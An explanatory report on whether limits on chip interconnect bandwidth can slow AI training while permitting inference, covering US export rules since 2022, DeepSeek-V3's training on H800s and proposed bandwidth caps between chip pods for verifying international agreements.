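# Whether limits on chip interconnect bandwidth stay effective as AI training and inference change

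## The traffic that training and inference send between chips

Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data per second that a chip, or a group of chips, can exchange with others. Large AI models run on many chips at once, and a chip sits idle while it waits for data from the others. Some export rules have restricted the sale of chips with very fast links, and some proposals for international agreements would slow the links between groups of chips inside data centers. Both rest on the assumption that training a model (producing it from data) takes far more communication than inference (running the finished model for its users). If so, a bandwidth limit could slow training while barely affecting inference. The assumption fits the way developers have usually trained and served large models, but their methods are changing, and the same limit may not work with newer methods.

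### Why one model occupies many chips

A language model consists mostly of weights, which are numbers arranged in layers. It handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, which every layer transforms with its weights and passes to the next. The weights have to sit in fast memory beside the processors, and a large model has too many of them for one chip. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion weights, which fill 810 GB at 16 bits (two bytes) each. The H100, a widely used AI chip of that time, holds 80 GB, so even a server with eight of them cannot run the model at that precision, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points out. Chips have gained memory since then, and the current Rubin chip from NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, holds 288 GB. But models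 have also grown. NVIDIA's training comparison for Rubin uses a model with ten trillion weights, which at two bytes each would fill 70 such chips on their own.

Inference now needs a system of many chips that exchange data constantly, which is fairly new. Before large language models, inference in data centers usually ran on one chip while training needed a supercomputer, according to Ma and Patterson (2026) in *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware*. Much of the intuition that inference needs little communication dates from those years.

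Developers also spread training across more chips to save time. One copy of the model, even on a hundred chips, would take far too long to process trillions of tokens, so developers train many copies in parallel. Based on the figures that Scher and Thiergart collect for Llama 3.1, each copy occupied 128 chips during most of the training, and about 128 copies shared each batch of 16 million tokens, for a total of about 16,000 chips.

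### Three tiers of links

Bandwidth figures are easy to misread because chip makers and network engineers count differently. Chip makers tend to give bytes per second (B/s) and add the two directions together, while network engineers give bits per second (b/s), eight to the byte, and usually count one direction. A chip link of 1.8 TB/s therefore carries 0.9 TB/s, or 7.2 Tb/s, in each direction, which is nine times the bandwidth of an 800 Gb/s network link. Converting bytes to bits without first halving the chip figure would give a factor of 18.

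The fastest links run inside a server or a rack. NVIDIA's current rack, the Vera Rubin NVL72, joins 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, the commonest kind of AI chip) through a system named NVLink, at 3 TB/s per GPU, or 1.5 TB/s in each direction. The company had announced 3.6 TB/s in January 2026 and later lowered the figure, as the Hungarian magazine PCWPlus' *Az Nvidia csökkentette a Vera Rubin hivatalos sávszélességi adatait* reported in November. Even the lower figure is more than three times the 900 GB/s, both directions together, that NVIDIA gives for the H100's generation. Other companies build such links as well. The system around Meta's own chip, the MTIA 300, provides 6.4 Tb/s per chip, presumably in each direction, according to Sunkad and Baldonado (2026), in *OCP Summit 2026*. A group of chips joined by links of this kind, with slower links to everything else, is a pod, and the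 point where data leaves it is the pod boundary. (Usage varies: Microsoft applies the word to several racks together.)

Data travels between racks over a network of switches and cables. Each Rubin GPU has 0.45 TB/s of network bandwidth (0.225 TB/s in each direction), which is 15 percent of its bandwidth inside the rack. According to Google Cloud, Google's equivalent network can connect 134,000 of its own chips, with up to 47 Pb/s (47 million Gb/s) between one half of the network and the other. That is at most 0.7 Tb/s in each direction for each chip.

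Links between sites are the newest tier. Companies build them because the largest training jobs are outgrowing the power and floor space of any single facility. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) gives this reason for joining its data centers near Atlanta and in Wisconsin by a dedicated fiber network. Meta's *Building Prometheus* (2026) describes 16 to 48 Pb/s between a pair of regions, while DriveNets, a network supplier, reports 111.2 Tb/s between two clusters 83 km apart. Neither figure is specified as one-way or two-way. The bandwidth available to each chip is more informative than the total. In Meta's design, the networks within the buildings can typically carry about 4.5 times as much traffic as the links to the layer that joins the buildings. If chips with 800 Gb/s network links all sent data out of their buildings at once, each would get roughly 180 Gb/s in each direction, or 0.02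 TB/s.

Engineers call the three tiers scale-up, scale-out and scale-across. The bandwidth available to each chip falls roughly five- to tenfold from one tier to the next, so developers try to keep the heaviest traffic on the shortest links.

### Four ways to divide the work

The amount of data that crosses each tier depends on how a developer divides a model and its work among the chips. Four methods are common, and large systems combine several of them.

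In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and works on different text. In tensor parallelism, each chip in a group holds a slice of every layer's weights, computes a partial result and combines it with the others' before the next layer can start. The chips combine results many times for each token, so tensor parallelism normally stays inside a pod.

Pipeline parallelism puts successive layers on different chips, and only the intermediate results, called activations, pass from one chip to the next. Activations take up much more space than text. In Llama 3.1 405B, a token's number in the vocabulary fits in 17 bits, while the activations for that token between two layers are 16,384 numbers of 16 bits each, or about 33 kB.

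Mixture-of-experts models send each token to only a few of many sub-networks, called experts. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 256 of them. Expert parallelism places the experts on different chips, so a token's activations have to travel to the chosen experts and back at every mixture-of-experts layer, and any chip may need to send data to any other.

### One training step

A training step begins when each copy of the model receives its share of the batch. Each Llama copy received 16 sequences of 8,192 tokens, less than 300 kB of data. In the forward pass, the chips run this text through the model's layers and predict the next token at each position. At this stage, chips exchange data only with other chips in the same copy. This tensor, pipeline and expert traffic mostly uses links inside the rack, but some passes between racks if the copy is larger than one pod.

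The chips then compare the predictions with the real text and work backward from the last layer to the first, calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. This backward pass takes about twice as much calculation as the forward pass and produces similar traffic within the copy. Its result is the gradient, a set of corrections with one entry per weight, so it is about as large as the model.

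Each copy now has a different gradient because it has processed different text. The copies have to average their gradients before they update their weights. In the simplest arrangement, every copy sends its gradient to a central server, which returns the average. For Llama, each copy would send 810 GB and receive 810 GB at every step. Real systems instead pass partial sums among the chips, and each chip handles only the slice of the model that it stores. With 128 chips to a copy, a slice is about 6 GB. This traffic crosses the links between racks, and also the links between sites if the copies are at different sites. Part of the exchange can overlap with the backward pass, since the gradients for the last layers are ready first. Every copy then applies the same update, so they all start the next step with identical weights.

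A common variant, fully sharded data parallelism, saves memory by storing only a slice of the weights on each chip and fetching the rest when a layer needs them. Both weights and gradients then cross the network during every step.

### One inference request

An inference request arrives as text. A prompt of 2,000 tokens amounts to about 4 kB, which any network link can carry. In the first phase, called prefill, the chips process all the prompt's tokens in parallel, as in the forward pass of training, and calculation usually limits the speed. The chips store intermediate results for every token in the key-value (KV) cache to avoid recomputing them.

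In decode, the next phase, the model produces its answer one token at a time. For each token, the chips read weights and the KV cache from memory and do comparatively little arithmetic with them, so memory speed limits how fast they generate tokens. The chips that share the model still exchange data at every layer, but Ma and Patterson note that the messages are often small and frequent, so the delay of each message matters more than the bandwidth of the link.

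Prefill and decode strain the hardware differently, so operators often run them on separate servers. The KV cache then has to move from the prefill chips to the decode chips, and if these are in different racks, it crosses the network between them. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and it holds far more data per token than the token itself. Apart from this transfer, only the prompt and the answer need to move in or out of the group of chips that serves the request.

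### Why copies exchange data in training and not in inference

A company with many users also runs many copies of its model for inference, yet these copies have nothing to exchange. The weights stay fixed, and the answer to one user's question does not depend on what another copy is doing for somebody else. An operator could cut the cable between two such copies and neither user would notice. In ordinary training, the weights change at every step and each change has to reflect the text that all the copies have read. Copies that stopped exchanging gradients would drift apart into separate models, each trained on a fraction of the data. (Low-communication training lets them drift for many steps and then reconciles them, which is one reason why the word "ordinary" matters.)

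Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured traffic between two small servers with two GPUs each and found about 100,000 times as much in training as in inference. Their models were small enough to fit on one or two GPUs, so each server could hold a complete copy and the link they measured ran between copies. The difference should be greatest in this arrangement. They also say that chips sharing a single copy communicate heavily in both training and inference.

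### Two kinds of control

An export threshold is a chip specification above which a government requires an export license. The United States applied one to interconnect bandwidth from October 2022. It covers the chip's own links, regardless of what the buyer later connects to them. Officials can check it against the maker's specifications before the sale, without access to the data center. Its drawback is that it doesn't distinguish between uses, since slow links equally slow the exchange of gradients in training and the tensor-parallel traffic of inference. Buyers are also free to buy more chips or divide the work so that the chips send less data.

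A bandwidth cap limits the data that may cross a pod boundary, to allow inference while slowing large training runs. Chips inside the pod keep their full speed. Scher and Thiergart propose network equipment with a fast and a slow setting, which inspectors and security cameras could check without seeing anyone's code, weights or data. They adapted the idea from a 2024 proposal by Kulp and colleagues to manufacture chips in a "fixed set", a small group with fast links between its chips and no easy way to connect it to other groups. Network equipment works with chips already in use, and inspectors can adjust the limit when technology changes. But it requires the owner's cooperation for as long as the limit lasts, and a country that wants to leave the agreement can swap the equipment back.

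A cap is therefore more precise than an export threshold, because it can apply only to the links between copies of a model, where training and inference differ most. An export threshold applies to all of a chip's links, including those within a copy.

### The traffic ratio and inversion

One number expresses how much room either control has. The traffic ratio is the bandwidth that full-speed training needs across a given boundary, divided by what inference needs across the same boundary:

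traffic ratio = bandwidth needed for training ÷ bandwidth needed for inference

If the ratio is 1,000, a regulator can set a limit well above what inference needs and still slow training by a large factor. If it is 2, a limit that doesn't slow inference can at most halve the speed of training. If it is below 1, which is called inversion, any limit strict enough to slow training slows inference first. Scher and Thiergart say inversion might make caps on bandwidth between pods ineffective.

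Training and inference traffic can be compared only across a specified boundary between groups of chips. If each group holds a complete copy of the model, training sends gradients across the boundary and inference sends only text, so the ratio of training to inference traffic is enormous. If prefill and decode run in different pods, inference must send the KV cache across the same kind of boundary, and the ratio drops even though training hasn't changed.

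The result is different again when the boundary cuts through a copy of the model, halfway up its layers. For each token, training sends one set of activations up and a gradient of the same size back down, while prefill sends only the activations. But prefill skips the backward pass, so the same chips, working equally efficiently, can process about three tokens in the time they would need to train on one. Prefill therefore needs about three times the upward bandwidth of training. The ratio of training traffic to inference traffic in that direction is then about one third, so inference can need more bandwidth than training even with conventional methods. Decode processes far fewer tokens per second and would push the ratio back up, so the figure for a real service depends on its mix of prefill and decode.

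Pod size matters for the same reason. A model like Llama 3.1 405B fits inside a pod of about a hundred chips, so inference stays within the pod. The model does not fit in a pod of four H100s, so inference has to send activations across the pod boundary. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an operator could use pods this small to show that it is not running large models. A large pod, however, might hold a whole training run. The 72 GPUs in a Vera Rubin rack have 20.7 TB of memory in total, compared with 640 GB in a server with eight H100s. A developer who can fit a training run into one rack sends almost nothing across the pod boundary, so a cap there would not slow that run, however low the regulator set it.

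## Interconnect bandwidth in US export rules since 2022

In October 2022 the United States made interconnect bandwidth one of two tests for whether an AI chip needed a license for export to China. It dropped the bandwidth test a year later. In April 2025 it used interconnect bandwidth as a reason to restrict one chip, and since January 2026 it has required some exporters to report a chip's bandwidth, although no limit applies.

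### The October 2022 thresholds

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), the Commerce Department's export control agency, required a license for chips that met both a bandwidth threshold and a performance threshold. The bandwidth threshold was 600 GB/s of data exchanged with other chips, adding up both directions and all inputs and outputs. The performance threshold was a score of 4,800, calculated as trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the operation, so a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores exactly 4,800. This measure became total processing performance, or TPP, in 2023. Officials were to review most applications for China with a presumption of denial.

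The 600 GB/s limit did not cover links to memory, so a chip could read its own memory at any speed. It did cover any speed that a chip was "programmable to have", so a maker couldn't comply by slowing the links with a setting that the buyer could reverse. For both measures, the highest value in the maker's manual or brochure counted.

The two numbers closely match those of the A100, NVIDIA's main data center chip from 2020, which has links of 600 GB/s and a score of 4,992. The agency's stated concerns included AI and supercomputers for weapons design, and a supercomputer consists of many processors that constantly exchange data.

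The same rule also set a lower threshold of 150 GB/s, regardless of a chip's processing performance, but only for anti-terrorism controls on countries such as Iran and North Korea. For China, the license requirement applied only if a chip met both of the main conditions, so a maker could avoid it by lowering either figure below its threshold.

### The A800 and H800

In November 2022, NVIDIA announced the A800, an A100 with its link speed lowered to 400 GB/s. In 2023 it sold a version of the A100's successor, the H100, in China as the H800, with the link speed lowered from 900 GB/s to 400 GB/s. Including the 128 GB/s connection to the host computer, the H800's total was 528 GB/s, below the 600 GB/s threshold. Both chips kept their full speed in the kinds of arithmetic that AI uses.

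The table gives approximate figures for the server versions of these chips and two later ones, the H20 and H200. The TPP values follow from the chips' arithmetic speeds.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips, both directions | Memory bandwidth | Above the 2022 thresholds? | Above the 2023 thresholds? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s | No | Yes |
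| H100 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s | No | No |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s | Yes | Yes |

On the H800, NVIDIA slowed only the links inside the server. Between servers, the chip could use the same network cards as the H100, commonly at 400 Gb/s (50 GB/s) per chip in each direction. The threshold therefore had little practical effect on the exchange of gradients between copies of a large model. It mainly slowed the tensor-parallel and expert-parallel traffic inside a server, which inference also depends on.

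### Why the Commerce Department dropped the test

In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) replaced the pair of conditions with thresholds that ignore link speed. A data center chip needed a license if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, and it keeps a maker from avoiding the license requirement just by making chips smaller. If NVIDIA cut an H100 into four equal parts, each would have a TPP of about 3,960, but its performance density would still be about 19.

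A lower tier covered less powerful chips, which companies could export after notifying the government. A chip fell into this tier if it had a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2.

In its summary of the changes, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it dropped the interconnect bandwidth parameter because of public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the 2022 rule had affected national security. In the rule itself, the agency wrote that it had learned that some chips outside the controls "could provide nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside them. The description fits the A800 and H800, though the passage names neither, and Digitimes listed the A800 among the chips that the new parameters affected. Officials who briefed reporters wanted a "bright line", according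 to Export Compliance Daily, and one said the density test was meant to stop buyers from combining small chips to match a large one.

One passage in the 2023 document contradicts this. When a commenter asked for a clearer definition of the transfer rate, the agency replied that it "retains this parameter" in the revised entry. The reply looks like a drafting error, because the revised thresholds contain no transfer rate and the agency's own summary confirms the removal.

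Removing the interconnect condition made the controls stricter. Previously, a chip needed a license only if it met both the processing performance and interconnect conditions, so chipmakers could avoid the controls by using slower links. After the change, the A800 and H800 needed licenses based on their processing performance alone.

### DeepSeek-V3

The best evidence of how slower links affect a developer appeared after the rule had changed. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes in detail how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its model DeepSeek-V3 on 2,048 H800s. The model has 671 billion weights and uses 37 billion of them for each token. Pretraining, the main phase of training, covered 14.8 trillion tokens and took 2.66 million chip-hours over less than two months. DeepSeek reported results comparable to those of the leading American models of the time.

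In nearly every layer of DeepSeek's mixture-of-experts model, each token goes to eight of 256 experts, which the company spread over 64 chips in eight servers. DeepSeek estimated that moving data between the servers took about as long as the calculations. If the chips had done one and then the other, they would have spent about half their time waiting for data.

DeepSeek dealt with this mainly by scheduling. Its training software, DualPipe, feeds batches of text into the pipeline of layers from both ends. Each chip then always has two pieces of work, so it can calculate on one while the data for the other is in transit. Nearly all of the communication overlaps with calculation this way, but the transfers still use processing capacity. DeepSeek set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each H800 to run them and wrote low-level code for those units.

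The engineers also changed the model to suit the hardware. They limited each token to experts in at most four servers, when it might otherwise have had to reach all eight. A token crosses the network once for each server, and the links inside that server pass it on to the chips that hold the chosen experts. DeepSeek also sent tokens to the experts as 8-bit numbers, half the usual size, although it returned the results at 16 bits. It used no tensor parallelism in training because the method was inefficient over the H800's reduced links, according to the company's paper *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao et al., 2025).

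With this design, the network between servers, which the 2022 threshold had not slowed, replaced the links inside each server as the main constraint. DeepSeek put the usable speed of the internal links at 160 GB/s in each direction, compared with 50 GB/s for the network. The internal links can therefore forward a token to an average of 3.2 experts in the time it takes to arrive over the network. A token that uses eight experts in four servers needs an average of only two per server.

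The most visible loss of computing capacity is the 20 processing units, which make up 15 percent of each chip. Some of them would have been needed on H100s too, because the transfers between servers would have been the same. A rough comparison with Llama 3.1 405B also suggests a modest loss. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, so DeepSeek's chips averaged about 340 trillion useful operations per second. Meta trained Llama on 15.6 trillion tokens in 30.8 million H100-hours, which is about the same speed per chip. However, DeepSeek did much of its arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process twice as fast as the 16-bit numbers Meta used, so its chips were further from their maximum speed. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much of that gap comes from the slower links. The slower links also took engineering time to work around, but most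 of that work doesn't need repeating, because DeepSeek published its methods and others can copy them.

DeepSeek's case shows that cutting the bandwidth of links inside a server by a little more than half did not prevent a competent team from training a strong model at a reasonable cost. It is much weaker evidence about stricter limits, because DeepSeek had computing power equal to that of 2,048 H100s and an unrestricted network between its servers. Nobody has published a run of the same model on H100s for comparison. DeepSeek also had other reasons for some of its design choices, since a model that uses few of its weights for each token also needs less computation to run.

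The case also does not show that chip controls in general are futile. A developer can compensate for slow interconnects by running communication and calculation at the same time, but has no similar way to make up for a shortage of computing power. DeepSeek would have needed about 13,700 H20s to match the arithmetic throughput of its 2,048 H800s. More efficient methods can reduce the arithmetic needed, but developers with unrestricted chips can use them too.

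### The H20 and the return of bandwidth in April 2025

NVIDIA designed the H20 in response to the 2023 thresholds. It is about the same size as the H100, but much of its arithmetic capacity is disabled. Its TPP of 2,368 is just below 2,400, and its performance density of about 2.9 is below 3.2, so exporting it did not require even notification. Link speed and memory bandwidth no longer counted toward the thresholds, so NVIDIA restored the links to 900 GB/s and gave the chip faster memory than the H100's.

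The H20 has about a seventh of the H800's processing performance and more than twice its link speed, so it has 15 times as much link bandwidth per operation. NVIDIA designed both chips for the same customers, and the difference between them reflects what each rule measured.

Critics called the H20 an inference chip because generating text depends more on memory and link speed than on arithmetic. Verdict, citing Bloomberg, described it as weaker than NVIDIA's best chips for training but suitable for inference. Matt Pottinger, a former US deputy national security adviser, and other former officials and analysts made the argument in a July 2025 letter to the Commerce Secretary. They worried about reasoning models, which depend heavily on inference because they generate long chains of text before they answer.

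On April 9, 2025, the US government told NVIDIA that the H20 needed a license for China. According to the securities filing in which NVIDIA disclosed the decision, the requirement also covered any other chip "achieving the H20's memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, or combination thereof". The filing doesn't give numerical bandwidth limits or explain what would count as a combination. The government's stated reason was the risk that the chips would end up in a supercomputer in China. NVIDIA took a $4.5 billion charge for unsold stock and purchase commitments, in a quarter when it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s (NVIDIA, 2025).

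In 2022 a chip needed a license only if it had both fast links and high processing performance, so the H800, a powerful chip with slow links, was exempt. In 2025 either fast links or fast memory could be enough, which extended the license requirement to the H20, a chip weak at arithmetic. This change did not last long in its original form. Fortune (2025) reported that the administration signaled during the summer that it might allow H20 sales after all, as part of a trade truce with China.

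### The January 2026 rule

The next rule covered a much stronger chip, the H200, which has the H100's processing performance, more and faster memory, and full-speed links. Its TPP is more than three times the 4,800 threshold, so it had already needed an export license, with a presumption of denial. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since January 15, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for exports from the United States to China and Macau.

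A chip qualifies for this review if its TPP is less than 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth is less than 6,500 GB/s. AI chips hold weights and the KV cache in DRAM. The H200, at about 15,800 and 4,800 GB/s, is well within both limits, while AMD's MI325X, at about 20,900 and 6,000 GB/s, only just fits. *New BIS Licensing Policy for H200s*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, points out that memory bandwidth also matters for training, because it allows developers to train larger models and use the chips more efficiently. The new memory bandwidth limit therefore affects training as well as inference.

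Interconnect bandwidth is not among the criteria, but applicants must report it, along with TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and power consumption. The definition of interconnect bandwidth resembles the one from 2022 but leaves out links between chips in the same package. An independent US laboratory must check a sample from each shipment before export. Applicants must also explain any changes to a chip model's specifications since its launch, and only chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026 are eligible. These two requirements make it hard to design a new version around the thresholds, as NVIDIA did with the H800 and H20.

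The rule has a small gap in how it treats memory. When a chip reaches DRAM over its interconnect, that bandwidth can count as interconnect bandwidth instead of DRAM bandwidth, and only DRAM bandwidth is limited. If a future rule kept these definitions but allowed new chip designs, makers could stay under the DRAM limit by moving memory traffic onto the interconnect.

The other conditions concern quantity and use. For each product, the total processing performance sent to China may not exceed half of what the maker has shipped to customers in the United States. Exporters must also show that sales to China won't delay American orders, rule out military users, and list certain foreign customers who will use the chips remotely. (Remote access is also the subject of a separate rule from November 2026.)

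### Where sales stand in late 2026

Washington has approved far more chips for China than China has received. Records released by a House committee in November show licenses for more than 879,000 NVIDIA and AMD chips between December 2025 and May 2026, with the entries marked "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*, 2026). All four Chinese companies the committee highlighted are on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military backing (Deccan Chronicle, *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months*, 2026).

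In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told Congress that H200 exports had so far been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). In August, China let in a limited number for ByteDance and Tencent under import licenses granted case by case. Each company had US permission for up to about 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026).

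On November 17, NVIDIA's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped shipping licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its sales forecast. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) put sales of these products to China at $2.4 billion for the quarter ended October 25. That is about 2 percent of the $107.6 billion NVIDIA earned from data center products that quarter.

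Beijing has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. Several large internet companies have received about 10,000 each, while around 600,000 are in Hong Kong pending permission to enter the mainland, according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. An H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars, so the $2.4 billion can account for only a small part of that stock. At the end of 2026, Chinese import policy limits the supply of H200s to the mainland more than any technical threshold in the American rules does.

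### A badly set threshold or a poor choice of parameter

One explanation for why the 2022 threshold did so little to slow training is that the Commerce Department set it badly. It used the link speed of a 2020 chip as the limit and exempted any chip below it, however powerful. To comply, NVIDIA only had to cut the A100's link speed by a third. A stricter threshold that applied regardless of processing performance might have worked much better. The 150 GB/s limit in the anti-terrorism controls would have left the H800 with little more than its connection to the host computer, which runs at 64 GB/s in each direction. DeepSeek's design would not have worked in the same form, because it relied on links inside the server that were about three times as fast as the network between servers.

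The alternative explanation is that interconnect bandwidth is a poor place to set a threshold. Developers can reduce communication or run it at the same time as calculation, and once one developer publishes a method, others can easily adopt it. They can also rearrange the work to rely on links that the threshold does not affect. Most importantly, the links on a chip carry traffic for inference as well as training. For example, the US government used interconnect bandwidth in 2022 to help define a powerful general-purpose chip, and in 2025 to help restrict a chip that worried critics mainly because of its use for inference.

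Neither the 2023 decision to drop the parameter nor DeepSeek-V3 settles the question. The decision closed a loophole without testing a stricter limit, and the H800s used to train DeepSeek-V3 still had fast links. The first explanation also overlooks that a stricter threshold would have impaired inference. A chip with 150 GB/s of link bandwidth would have been bad at serving any large model that has to be spread over several chips. If the aim is to restrict both training and inference, a threshold on processing performance is simpler and harder to design around, although the H20 shows that it has to be combined with one on memory bandwidth. A threshold on interconnect bandwidth is mainly useful for slowing training while permitting inference, and a chip's specifications are too coarse for that.

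## Caps on bandwidth between groups of chips

A cap on bandwidth between pods can be far stricter than an export threshold because it does not limit the links inside a pod. The strictest cap researchers have proposed would let through about a millionth of the data that ordinary training sends between pods. Another proposal sets the cap a thousand times higher. Published tests of bandwidth caps have so far been small.

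### From the Fixed Set to network equipment

The idea goes back to the Fixed Set that Kulp and colleagues proposed at RAND, an American research institute. In the version described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod and authorizes each one to connect only to the others in that pod. A protected hardware component confirms that the connections are genuine. The chips also check for changes, such as altered firmware or an additional chip, and stop working if they detect any. Repair is a practical difficulty because chips in large clusters fail regularly, and the pod has to accept legitimate replacements while rejecting all other new chips.

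A government could require such a design in its export rules. The policy paper *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* recommends "bandwidth bottlenecking" and selling chips in fixed sets as ways to stop buyers from training models without authorization.

O'Gara and colleagues also discuss a limit on the number of chips that may connect, which a regulator could adjust later. Cluster management software could enforce either kind of limit, since it already shows operators how their chips are connected, but it may be easy to tamper with. Network cards and switches could also enforce a limit, but each receives information only about the devices attached to it, which makes it hard to count the chips in a cluster. A bandwidth limit avoids this problem because each device only has to measure the traffic on its own link.

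This makes network equipment a natural place for the cap that Scher and Thiergart propose. They rate it highly feasible and expect development to take less than two years. Companies already use a similar limit for security. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, Anthropic limits outgoing bandwidth so that a thief would need a long time to copy a model's weights out of a data center. The right level depends on the purpose. A cap that makes a gradient take ten hours to leave a pod probably makes training across pods not worthwhile, but a thief could easily wait ten hours for the weights.

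### The gap between gradients and text

Sarbakysh and Moskvin give the simplest estimate of the gap, using DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. They assume each pod holds a complete copy of the model. At two bytes per weight, the gradient is 1.34 TB, and each pod must send one gradient and receive another at every training step. If a step lasts ten seconds, the traffic in both directions totals about 270 GB/s. They round this down to 10¹¹ bytes per second (100 GB/s).

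In inference, only text crosses the pod boundary. Measurements by the research firm SemiAnalysis suggest current hardware can process up to about 10,000 tokens per second per GPU with this model, so a pod of 72 GPUs would handle 720,000 tokens per second. At two bytes per token, that is 1.4 MB/s, or roughly 10⁶ bytes per second. The traffic ratio is therefore about 100,000.

These inputs are rough, but the ratio would still be 1,000 if the training figure were ten times too high and the inference figure ten times too low. The assumption that each pod holds a complete copy matters more, because the ratio would be much lower without it.

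### A cap of 1 Mb/s

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart calculated a cap from Meta's published figures for Llama 3.1 405B. Their pod consists of the 128 H100s that held one copy of the model. In ordinary training, the pod must send an 810 GB gradient and receive another in every step of about 6.2 seconds, which requires 131 GB/s in each direction.

The inference estimate starts from a test in which 16 GPUs read 5,000 prompt tokens per second. At that rate, a pod of 128 GPUs would read 40,000 tokens per second and, at 17 bits per token, receive 85 KB/s. Decode is slower, with the same 16 GPUs generating about 1,000 tokens per second, so a full pod would send only 17 KB/s. A check based on how quickly each pod took in text during Llama's training gives 45 KB/s. Training needs about 1.5 million times as much bandwidth as inference, based on the highest of these figures, 85 KB/s.

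If developers always trained this way, a regulator could set the cap almost anywhere in that range. But low-communication training needs far less bandwidth, so Scher and Thiergart chose a cap that would slow it too. They assumed that a developer could make each update a hundred times smaller and send it a hundred times less often:

131 GB/s ÷ (100 × 100) = 13.1 MB/s in each direction

The pod would exchange 8.1 GB across its boundary every 620 seconds. The proposed cap of 1 Mb/s (125 KB/s) in each direction is meant to slow the run about a hundredfold, because the same 8.1 GB would then take 18 hours to cross. Inference at 85 KB/s would still fit under the cap, which is about 50 percent higher.

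The assumed 10,000-fold saving is the weakest part of the calculation. It multiplies two factors, one from pretraining experiments with small models and the other from a fine-tuning method. Nobody had shown that the two could be multiplied, and Scher and Thiergart describe the adjustment as a large source of error. If developers saved another factor of ten, the cap would slow training only about tenfold, and a lower cap would begin to slow inference.

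They also considered training a very deep model with pipeline parallelism between pods, so that activations cross the boundary instead of gradients. With 128 pods, the cap would let through 12.5 tokens per second, or 1,250 if the developer could compress activations a hundredfold. Llama's training processed 2.6 million tokens per second, about 2,000 times the compressed rate, but this comparison overstates the cap's effect because the imagined model is 128 times deeper than Llama. If it also had 128 times as many weights, the same chips would process only about 20,000 tokens per second without any cap. The cap would then slow training about 16 times with hundredfold compression, which is a very generous assumption for the developer, and about 1,600 times without compression.

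Inference is already fast enough to exceed the proposed cap of 1 Mb/s. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate 1.4 MB/s for a current pod, about eleven times the cap, even though their pod has fewer chips. To comply, such a pod would have to run at less than a tenth of its speed, unless the operator compressed the text before sending it. Scher and Thiergart presented 1 Mb/s only as an illustration, so this is not a mistake in their method, but it shows how quickly a fixed cap can become obsolete.

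### Loading a model through a capped link

A cap high enough for text is far too low for loading the model's weights. At 125 KB/s, Llama's weights would take 75 days to reach a pod's memory. Operators have to load weights when they start a pod, switch it to another model or install a new version, so they could not run a normal service under this cap.

Scher and Thiergart would solve this with the fast setting on their network equipment. Each pod could occasionally use full bandwidth, for example once every 48 hours, and would then return to the slow setting. Scher and Thiergart leave the details to later work.

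Sarbakysh and Moskvin ran into the same problem in their tests. Inference stayed below the limit, but loading a model exceeded it. They suggest measuring total traffic over a longer period or making an exception for rare bursts. The weights could also be sent through a server that the inspectors trust, which would check them before passing them to the pod.

They also note that loading a model moves data in one direction, whereas training needs both. Scher and Thiergart recommend separate limits for incoming and outgoing data. An inspector could therefore raise only the incoming limit while a model loads and keep the outgoing limit in force, provided the equipment can control each direction independently.

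### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin, supervised by Scher, ran their tests on two small servers, or nodes, with two A100s each. A single 100 Gb/s Ethernet link connected the nodes and could carry 12.5 GB/s in each direction. A small program on each node recorded traffic and reported it every 15 seconds. The system was set to raise an alert when traffic exceeded 1 MB/s or when more than 2 GB crossed the link within an hour.

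They ran several kinds of training and inference and measured the traffic between the nodes:

| Workload | Traffic between the nodes |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training of Llama 3.1 8B and a small mixture-of-experts model | 2 to 3 GB/s on average |
| Low-communication training of Llama 3.1 8B | Little between exchanges, with peaks of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Text inference | About 10 KB/s |
| Image generation | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
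| Video generation | Below 1 MB/s, with longer gaps between bursts |

The ordinary training runs used fully sharded data parallelism, which sends weights as well as gradients, so 2 to 3 GB/s is somewhat more than exchanging only gradients would require at the same speed. This difference is far too small to matter compared with the gap between training and text inference.

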